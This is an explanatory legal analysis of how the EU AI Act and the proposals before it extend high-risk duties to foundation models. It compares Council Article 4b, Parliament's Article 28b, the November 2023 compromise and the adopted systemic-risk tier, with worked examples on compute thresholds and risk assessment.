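# Extending the EU's high-risk AI duties to frontier foundation models: risk, design, energy and registration

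## High-risk systems, foundation models and the EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for permitted AI products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed similar duties for developers of foundation models, the large multi-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, without classifying the models themselves as high-risk. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks, meet design and environmental requirements, and register their models in an EU database. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept some of these duties, changed others and applied the heaviest only to the most capable models.

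Much of the dispute arises because the Act was designed to classify AI by use, and a foundation model has no particular use.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission, the EU executive that proposed the AI Act and enforces part of it, describes four levels of risk on its *AI Act* page. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell only after meeting a long list of requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes few rules on the remaining systems, which pose minimal or no risk.

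The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into the high-risk category. One, based on product safety law, covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product regulated by the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed this route. A component now counts as a safety component only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

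The other route is through the list of uses in Annex III, which includes exam scoring, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and several employment uses, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters.

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the legal definition of intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's own documentation. The provider is the company or body that develops a system and places it on the market under its own name. The same ranking software is therefore high-risk if its maker sells it for ranking job applicants, but not if the maker sells it for ranking holiday flats.

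There is a way out for minor tools. An Annex III system escapes the category if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them, absent proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

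A program that only converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify for the exemption from high-risk classification, but one that scores applicants almost certainly would not. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring someone's suitability for a job from their personal data is profiling in the ordinary legal sense. A provider that relies on the exemption must still write down its reasoning and register the system. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for giving companies a list of worked examples, and its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment until 23 July.

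### What follows from high-risk status

The main duties of a company that sells software for ranking job applicants are in Articles 8 to 17, 43 and 49 of the EU AI Act.

| Article | What the hiring tool's provider must do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, in light of the tool's intended purpose and the state of the art |
| 9 | Run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use, covering risks such as the unfair rejection of qualified applicants |
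| 10 | Train and test the tool on data that meet quality criteria, and check the data for bias |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Build the tool so that it records events automatically in logs |
| 13 | Give employers instructions that explain what the tool can do, where it fails and how to read its output |
| 14 | Design the tool so that a person can oversee it and override a ranking |
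| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 16 | Carry the provider's general responsibilities, such as putting its name on the tool and correcting faults |
| 17 | Operate a documented quality management system |
| 43 | Complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows before sale that the tool meets the requirements |
| 49 | Register itself and the tool in the EU database |

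The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside assessor, according to the recitals (explanatory preamble) of the amending EU regulation. Under the Act, the employer who uses the tool is a "deployer" and has separate, lighter duties.

Several of these requirements depend heavily on the intended purpose, most clearly Article 10. It requires training data to be representative, which nobody can judge without knowing whom the tool will assess and for what. A set of CVs that represents applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal may be useless for engineering jobs in Finland. Risk management under Article 9 also depends on the purpose, because it starts with the risks that arise when people use the tool as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. Logging and cybersecurity depend on the purpose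 much less.

### Why foundation models fit badly

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to many tasks. The term comes from researchers at Stanford University. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, a 2024 Stanford analysis, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues trace the definition to a 2021 paper and find that the later EU texts stay close to it.

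An AI system is a product that someone builds around a trained model by adding an interface, instructions and often a connection to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-4. The same model can be part of thousands of systems, including a translation service, a coding assistant and the hiring tool described above.

Under the classification test, a foundation model is not high-risk on its own if its developer's documentation describes only general abilities such as writing, summarising and answering questions, because none of these is an Annex III use. When a downstream provider (a company that builds a system on someone else's model) turns the model into a tool for ranking applicants, the tool becomes high-risk and the downstream provider takes on the full list of duties. But that company did not choose the training data and may know little about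 them. It can test the finished tool, but if the model underrates certain applicants, it cannot easily find out why or retrain the model.

Lawmakers could instead have treated a model as high-risk merely because someone could use it for hiring. Almost every foundation model would then qualify, including those that nobody uses for anything sensitive, and each developer would have to manage risks in settings it doesn't know about. There is also no good way to decide what data is representative for a model that might rank nurses, draft contracts and tutor children.

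Some dangers do not belong to any sensitive sector, which became a more pressing problem as models grew stronger. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that can help an amateur attack a power grid is dangerous because of what it can do, whatever purpose its documentation states, so it has no natural place in a list of uses like Annex III.

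Some high-risk duties suit foundation models better than others, which matters for all of Parliament's proposals. A developer can document a model, secure it against theft or test it for errors without knowing its final use, so these duties can be extended from systems to models fairly easily. Duties that assume a known group of affected people fit poorly.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk in the adopted Act

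The adopted Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline describes the Act as regulating AI systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" in place of "foundation model". The definition, which appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, covers a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. It applies regardless of how the developer releases the model. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, where the model learns from raw material without human labels, as typical but does not require it. It excludes models that a developer uses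 only for research, development or prototyping before any release.

The rules still apply when a developer keeps a model inside its own product. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system that it offers to others or puts into service. The exception covers only purely internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights, and the model must carry no systemic risk.

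All providers of general-purpose models must prepare documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties are somewhat lighter for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

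The Act defines systemic risk separately, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products built on the models.

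According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter this class in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, judged by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The second is by being designated as equivalent by the Commission, which may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers factors such as evaluation results and the number of business and individual users.

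Measuring capabilities is hard, so the Act adds a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

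Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Act counts cumulative training compute, so later fine-tuning adds to the total.

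The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues counted eight models above it, from seven developers, using estimates by the research organisation Epoch. These included GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and Mistral Large.

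Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the provider of a model above it may argue, with evidence about what the model can do, that the model presents no systemic risk. A model below the threshold may still be designated as presenting systemic risk. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It was still 10^25 in the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

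Readers of the Act easily confuse "high-risk" with "systemic risk". The Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their use, and models as posing systemic risk based mainly on their capabilities. A hiring tool built on a systemic-risk model involves both sets of rules, with the tool's provider responsible for the tool and the model's developer responsible for the model.

### From proposal to law

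The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament each added rules during the negotiations. The Council's version would have extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems through later legislation, while the Parliament's listed separate duties for foundation models. Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. European Sources Online lists the dates of the main steps from the Council's position to publication.

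| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments enter into force |
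| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties begins |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin to apply to regulated products |

### What applies now

As of December 2026, the rules for models apply but the main rules for high-risk systems do not. Providers have had to meet the model duties since 2 August 2025, although those with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

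The high-risk rules should mostly have started on that same day in August 2026, with those for regulated products a year later. But national authorities were missing because many governments were slow to set them up. Also missing were harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a company a legal presumption of compliance if it follows them. The Commission had requested these from the European standards bodies in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

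The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's note on the vote, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amending regulation sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The high-risk regime was the older part of the law and Parliament's template for the foundation-model duties, yet the model duties came into operation first. Any comparison today is therefore between model duties that companies already follow and high-risk duties that have mostly not been put into practice.

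The postponement refers only to Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 43 and 49, on conformity assessment and registration, are in Section 5, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. This probably changes little in practice, because both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed.

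A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals to the amendments extend this exemption to every later copy of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030.

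## Three ways of extending high-risk duties to models

Between 2022 and 2024, EU lawmakers tried three legal ways to give developers of foundation models duties like those for high-risk systems. The Council adapted the high-risk requirements, Parliament wrote a parallel list, and the adopted Act created a separate tier for systemic-risk models. The approach largely determines which developers have duties and who works out the details.

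Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compare adding such rules to fitting a square peg into a round hole, because the Commission had built its draft around intended purpose. They trace that approach to a Commission White Paper of February 2020. The Commission kept it when proposing the Act, although GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, had come out ten months earlier, in June 2020. They also argue that policymakers noticed the gap only after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. That may be true of Parliament, but the member states' ambassadors had already agreed the Council's text on 18 November.

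### Direct application: Article 4b

The Council of the European Union put its rules on "general purpose AI systems" in a separate title of the draft. The rules also covered models that were not yet part of a system, because Article 4a applied them even where a provider sold a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning to its customer. Article 4b applied the full set of requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity, to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one, a test that almost any capable language model would meet.

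The high-risk articles refer repeatedly to the system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose system lacks. Under Article 4b(6), those references were therefore to be read as meaning the system's *possible* use as a high-risk system. ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, saw this as a version of "foreseeable use".

The substitution makes the articles readable, but it doesn't supply the missing information. The Council's Article 10, for instance, required providers to consider the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which they intend the system to operate. After the substitution, that meant every setting in which someone might put the model to a high-risk use.

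The Council saw the difficulty and wanted the Commission to adapt each requirement to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have done this through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it makes under an existing law with the member states' involvement. It would have had to adopt them within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The duties would have begun only when the implementing acts applied. According to the Council's cover note, this arrangement also left the member states "the final say" on how the requirements would work.

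Besides setting requirements for the system itself, Article 4b gave the provider many of the procedural duties that come with high-risk status: a conformity assessment, registration, the CE marking that shows a product meets EU rules, and monitoring after sale. The provider could carry out the assessment itself. It had to keep its technical documentation for ten years and give downstream providers the information they needed for their own compliance. The main duty Article 4b left out was a quality management system.

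Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions or accompanying information. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion was invalid if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate measures against it.

It is hard to say how broad this exemption was. A developer could try to leave the regime altogether by adding one sentence to its terms of use. But anyone who sells a capable model to thousands of customers has some reason to think that a few will ignore the terms, and on a strict reading that alone would rule out the exemption. Much would have depended on what regulators and courts accepted as a "sufficient" reason.

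Industry disliked both the exemption's limits and the reliance on later rules. In its *Comment on the Council’s General Approach* (2022), Bitkom, the German digital industry association with more than 2,000 member companies, opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act, arguing that this undermined the risk-based approach. It also objected that the Council was leaving the Commission to decide what providers must do, instead of settling this central question in the legislation. As a fallback, it proposed that a supplier should lose the exemption only if it promoted its system for high-risk uses, which would have made the exemption much wider.

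Microsoft (2023) went further in its recommendations to the negotiators that September, asking them to delete Articles 4a to 4c. It preferred Parliament's concept of a foundation model, but wanted the definition to cover models "intended to be" adapted and integrated into a range of downstream applications. Microsoft said this would avoid confusing models with applications. The change would also have made the developer's intention part of the test again, this time for whether a model counted as a foundation model.

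### A parallel list: Article 28b

Article 28b, in the text that the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal, applies to foundation models regardless of their possible uses. Every provider would have had to comply before putting a model on the market, whether it sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as a service or released it under an open-source licence. The article contained no threshold for computing power, capability or number of users, so a small laboratory's model would have been subject to the same seven duties as GPT-4.

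The table lists these seven duties, points (a) to (g) of Article 28b(2), alongside the corresponding high-risk rules and the adopted law. Article numbers in the outer columns refer to the adopted Act.

| Corresponding high-risk article | Parliament's duty for every foundation model | What the adopted Act has in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | (a) Identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law; document the risks that remain | Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks, for systemic-risk models only |
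| 10, data | (b) Use only datasets under appropriate data governance, with checks on sources and bias | No data quality duty; Article 53 requires documentation of the data, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | (c) Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life | Article 55: evaluate the model and protect it against attack, for systemic-risk models only |
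| None | (d) Use applicable standards to cut energy use, resource use and waste; make consumption measurable | No reduction duty; the documentation under Article 53 must state known or estimated energy consumption |
| 11 and 13, documentation and instructions | (e) Write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream providers | Article 53: similar duties for all models, with an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk |
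| 17, quality management | (f) Set up a quality management system, with room to experiment | No equivalent |
| 49, registration | (g) Register the model in the EU database | No registration; Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models, and the Commission publishes a list |

The Act kept only the documentation duty largely intact for models in general. It limited the risk and design duties to the top tier of models and reduced the data and energy duties mostly to disclosure.

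Outside the lettered list, the same text also required providers to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Providers of models used in generative AI also had to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Most of these duties would have applied without further legislation, unlike Article 4b. Parliament expected technical standards to fill them out, but it delayed only the energy-saving duty until the standards existed. Developers would have had to decide for themselves what "appropriate" levels of predictability or safety meant, with the state of the art as their guide.

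Parliament gave its reasons in Recital 60g, which cites the complexity of foundation models, their unexpected impact and the downstream provider's lack of control over their development. Parliament saw the resulting imbalance of power as a reason to share responsibility more fairly. It left out pre-trained models that are built for a narrower set of applications and cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks, because they are easier to interpret and predict.

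Recital 60g also contains the disclaimer that these duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". A disclaimer was useful because Article 28b was in the part of the draft on high-risk systems, between the rules for distributors and those for deployers.

The disclaimer did not weaken the seven duties, but it meant that a developer would not have had to complete a conformity assessment or put a CE marking on its model. According to Recital 60h, this was because expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and methods for outside audits were still under development. The recital recommends model evaluation and red-teaming (adversarial testing), and suggests independent evaluators. Article 28b also left out human oversight and most of the logging required of high-risk systems.

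The disclaimer that the model was not itself a high-risk system helped the businesses using it more than its developers. Without it, every one of those businesses would have become a deployer of a high-risk system. Parliament's text generally required deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. With the disclaimer, an employer using a CV-ranking tool built on the model would have had to make this assessment, but a bakery using a chatbot built on the same model to write its menus would not.

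The tool's compliance would still have depended partly on the model's developer. Parliament's Article 28 would have required a developer whose model went directly into a high-risk system to give the new provider technical documentation, information about the model's capabilities, and technical access or other help.

None of this became law. On 13 March 2024, after the deal with the Council, the European Parliament (2024) adopted a position that expressly replaced its amendments of June 2023.

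### The compromise of 28 November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, the Council and Parliament had incompatible texts, and France, Germany and Italy had just called for self-regulation of foundation models instead of binding duties. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, negotiated for the member states. In its note of 28 November, issued by the Council of the European Union, Spain observed that the two institutions had focused on different parts of the value chain but seemed to share "the same concerns and objectives". The proposal in the note's annex combined their methods and added a tier found in neither text.

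The top tier was for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model could enter it in three ways:

- by having high-impact capabilities, which the text presumed above 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- by having a significant impact on the EU market through its reach, which the text presumed once the model was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- by a decision that its capabilities or impact were equivalent.

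The classification article lists these points but does not specify whether a model must meet one or all of them. The next article, which sets out the procedure, treats either high-impact capabilities or market reach as enough. It gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets either condition, and allows the provider to argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

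Providers of all general-purpose models had to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools, write technical documentation, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and make generated content detectable as artificial. Only providers of models in the top tier also had to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Parliament's general risk duty thus came to apply only to a small group of providers and a smaller class of risks.

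The Presidency's compromise also left the details to codes of practice, which the Commission would encourage and providers would help to write. Article 4b had left them to implementing acts, and Article 28b had relied on standards and the state of the art. A provider that followed a code approved by the Commission would have a presumption of conformity, much as a manufacturer does when it follows a harmonised standard. A provider that did not follow one would have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

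Energy almost disappeared from the text. The annex on technical documentation asked for the number of FLOP used in training, the training time and the type of hardware, but not for energy consumption. The Presidency asked the member states whether they could accept "limited additions" to the codes on measuring energy use, but only for systemic-risk models. An engineer could roughly estimate energy use from the hardware and training time, but the text didn't require anyone to.

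Part of Article 4b also survived in the compromise. A provider of a general-purpose *system* that deployers could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose had to name those uses in its instructions and meet high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt through implementing acts. The test for excluding high-risk uses is much stricter than good faith. A footnote says that, besides a clause in its terms, the provider should have technical means of preventing those uses, such as making the system refuse certain prompts.

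The final negotiations in December changed several of these points. The summary that the Council of the European Union circulated in January 2024 gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 in the Council's negotiating mandate and above what Parliament had first wanted. Negotiators moved model evaluation from the duties for all models to those for systemic-risk models. They made the number of business users only a factor in designation, so reaching 10,000 no longer puts a model in the top tier by itself. They also added energy consumption to the documentation annex.

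The Council of the European Union describes two provisions that replaced the remnant of Article 4b. One requires providers of general-purpose systems to give downstream providers of high-risk systems the information they need. The other requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office when they think that a general-purpose system with a direct high-risk use breaks the rules. The adopted Act thus returned to the ordinary high-risk test for systems instead of direct application.

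### One model under each text

Suppose a company trains a language model called Alder with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The company sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the company's servers. Alder has 3,000 registered business users in the EU, and one of them uses it to build a CV-ranking tool.

**Article 4b** applies regardless of the amount of computation. Alder can serve as a component of a hiring tool, so its developer must meet the adapted high-risk requirements and complete a conformity assessment. If the Council's text had entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the real Act did, the Commission's deadline for the implementing acts would have been 1 February 2026. The developer would have had no duties under this article until those acts applied. It could try to avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its terms, but that would be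 difficult to defend once it knew about the CV-ranking tool.

Under **Article 28b**, Alder's developer has all seven duties before launch, along with the duties for generative AI, because Alder is a foundation model. Computation is again irrelevant, and so is the hiring tool. Because Alder is offered through an API, Recital 60f adds that the developer should cooperate with downstream providers for as long as it offers and supports the service, so that they can reduce risks properly. The developer could avoid this by handing over the model with extensive information about its data and development, though few companies that sell access through an API would want to do so. It could also restrict the service so that customers could comply without further help.

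**The November compromise.** Alder's training compute is half the threshold, and its 3,000 business users are well short of 10,000. The developer must evaluate and document the model but need not assess systemic risks unless the authorities decide that Alder's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of top-tier models. If Alder reached 10,000 business users, it would enter the top tier without any change to the model. If the developer also offered Alder as a chat assistant that employers could use directly to rank applicants, the assistant would come under the adapted high-risk requirements.

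**The adopted Act.** Alder exceeds the threshold by a factor of five, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission and, unless it rebuts the presumption, meet both the general duties and those for systemic risk. The maker of the hiring tool must meet the high-risk requirements, with the developer's documentation to help it.

If Alder were instead trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP and released as an open-source model, Article 28b would still impose every duty on the list, and Article 4b would still apply if someone could use the model for hiring. Under the adopted Act, the developer would mainly need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. The maker of the CV-ranking tool would have the same high-risk duties as before, but no right to the documentation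 that Article 53 requires from developers of closed models.

The adopted Act therefore places the heaviest duties on developers whose models could cause large-scale harm, and gives the least help to a company that builds a sensitive product on a small open model. Parliament's list would have given that company more help, but it would also have placed the full set of duties on the model's developer. Article 4b might have helped too, but how much would have depended on implementing acts that the Commission never had to write.

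### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets separate duties for powerful models. Operators of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring must have a risk management plan, explain results where technically possible and provide for human oversight. The duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computation are fewer. Operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's lifetime and maintain a process for handling safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in the Spanish compromise, so Alder would fall below it. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

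Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 takes a similar route. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on it in 2025. The Senate's version has governance rules for high-risk systems and separate provisions for general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk. Developers of systems with systemic risk must test for reasonably foreseeable risks and document those they cannot mitigate. This duty is much like the one Parliament proposed for every foundation model in point (a) of its Article 28b, but it has the narrower scope that the EU finally chose.

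## Risk assessment and mitigation

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to start its risk assessment from the system's intended purpose, but the developer of a foundation model cannot do this. Parliament's Article 28b(2)(a) and the adopted Act's Article 55 each use a different starting point, which affects which dangers a developer must look for and how much risk may remain at release.

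### Article 9, step by step

In the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the maker of a CV-ranking tool has six things to do:

1. List the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. Unfair rejection of qualified applicants is the obvious one.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. An employer might let the tool reject people automatically, for example, although the instructions call for a human decision.
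3. Add risks that appear in monitoring data after sale, such as a fall in accuracy when employers start hiring for a new kind of job.
4. Adopt measures aimed at the risks.
5. Test the tool, before sale at the latest, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.
6. Make sure that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the tool as a whole.

Steps 4 and 5 alternate in practice, because the provider also uses the tests to choose its measures.

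The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual does not replace a feasible design fix. The provider must also consider what deployers are likely to know, and whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

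Showing that a system meets the thresholds in step 5 is harder than it seems. Suppose the maker allows its tool to reject qualified women at most 1 percentage point more often than qualified men. In a test on 1,000 of each, the tool rejects 10.5% of the women and 10% of the men. The gap is half a point, but the margin of error with samples this size is about 2.7 points, so the maker cannot yet claim to have met its limit. To meet a probabilistic threshold, such as 95% confidence that the gap is below one point, the maker would have to test far more people.

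Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The paragraph that lists the risk-management steps links the measures to risks found under intended use and leaves out misuse. But a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated, which makes a plan that ignores misuse hard to defend.

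The text requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify what level is acceptable or who decides. For a hiring tool, the provider initially makes this judgment and also carries out its own conformity assessment. If the provider cannot defend the remaining risk as acceptable, it must reduce the risk further or keep the tool off the market.

### Parliament's version

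Point (a) of the European Parliament's list reduces the duty to one sentence and omits the reference to intended purpose. The developer must show, through design, testing and analysis, that it has identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks", whatever use they come from. Point (a) adds the environment, democracy and the rule of law to the interests in Article 9. It does not limit the duty, as Article 9 does, to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce.

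Parliament wanted developers to address risks "prior and throughout development", which makes sense because some development choices are hard to reverse. For example, a developer can filter the training data to exclude instructions for making pathogens, but removing that knowledge from a finished model is much harder. Parliament suggested involving independent experts, but only as an example of an appropriate method.

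Point (a) is weaker than Article 9 on residual risk because it does not require the remaining risks to be acceptable. The developer only has to document the "remaining non-mitigable risks" after development. A developer could therefore have released a model with a grave risk that it could not reduce, as long as it documented that risk. Stanford researchers found that developers rarely documented such risks voluntarily. The word "non-mitigable" would still exclude a risk that the developer had simply found too expensive to reduce. However, a developer could argue about cost by citing the article's references to appropriate methods and the state of the art.

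### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The adopted Act narrows the duty to systemic risks and to the developers of the most capable models. Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate these risks "at Union level", including their sources, which may be a model's development, release or use. Like Parliament's text, Article 55 contains no test of acceptability.

Nine independent experts, including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025). They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. Following the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

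A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that explains how it will assess and mitigate risks. The signatory then assesses each model in four steps.

1. **Identification.** The company draws up an inventory of possible risks from research, incident reports and what it knows about the model. It must also consider a fixed catalogue of risks, and it writes scenarios of how each identified risk could lead to harm.
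2. **Analysis.** It gathers outside information, evaluates the model, models how the harm would come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number, a score or a verbal judgement.
3. **Acceptance.** It compares the results with criteria in its Framework and decides whether each risk, and the total, is acceptable.
4. **Mitigation.** If the answer is no, it adds safeguards and returns to the first step.

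The company must finish this cycle before release. It must repeat the cycle if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or if people start using the model in substantially different ways. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as each time training compute passes a certain amount. Before release, it also sends the AI Office a Model Report with the results.

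The company sets its own acceptable level of risk, within constraints that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. Its criteria must include measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of its models has reached. It must justify the criteria, apply a safety margin for testing errors and failed safeguards, and give the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it. A lenient company could still set its top tier so high that several generations of models stay below it. But it would have to do so in advance and in writing, which makes it harder to raise the threshold when a finished model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

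### Assessing a model without a purpose

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. A simple way to add it up over a year is:

expected harm = sum over all uses of (number of uses × chance of harm per use × severity)

Most of the harm from the hiring tool comes from wrongly rejecting qualified applicants. If the tool scores 20,000 qualified applicants a year and wrongly rejects 2% of them, it harms 400 people, and the provider can compare that with the error rate of human recruiters. A foundation model can cause harm in thousands of ways. The developer does not know the size of most of these harms before release, and the largest may come from a single attack.

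The phrase "intended purpose" appears five times in Article 9. Providers need an intended purpose to determine how many uses to assess, whom to include in the tests and which thresholds are sensible. It also separates use from misuse, because the Act defines foreseeable misuse as a departure from the intended purpose. A developer whose documentation describes a model as good for "writing and analysis" has not drawn that line, because writing a phishing email also fits the description.

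One reply is to assess what a model can do rather than how it is used. A developer can test for dangerous abilities without knowing its customers. The Code's catalogue takes this approach and covers the four kinds of danger that the Commission names, including cyber offence and loss of control. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists the same four as known unacceptable risks in a free template that companies can adapt into their own Framework.

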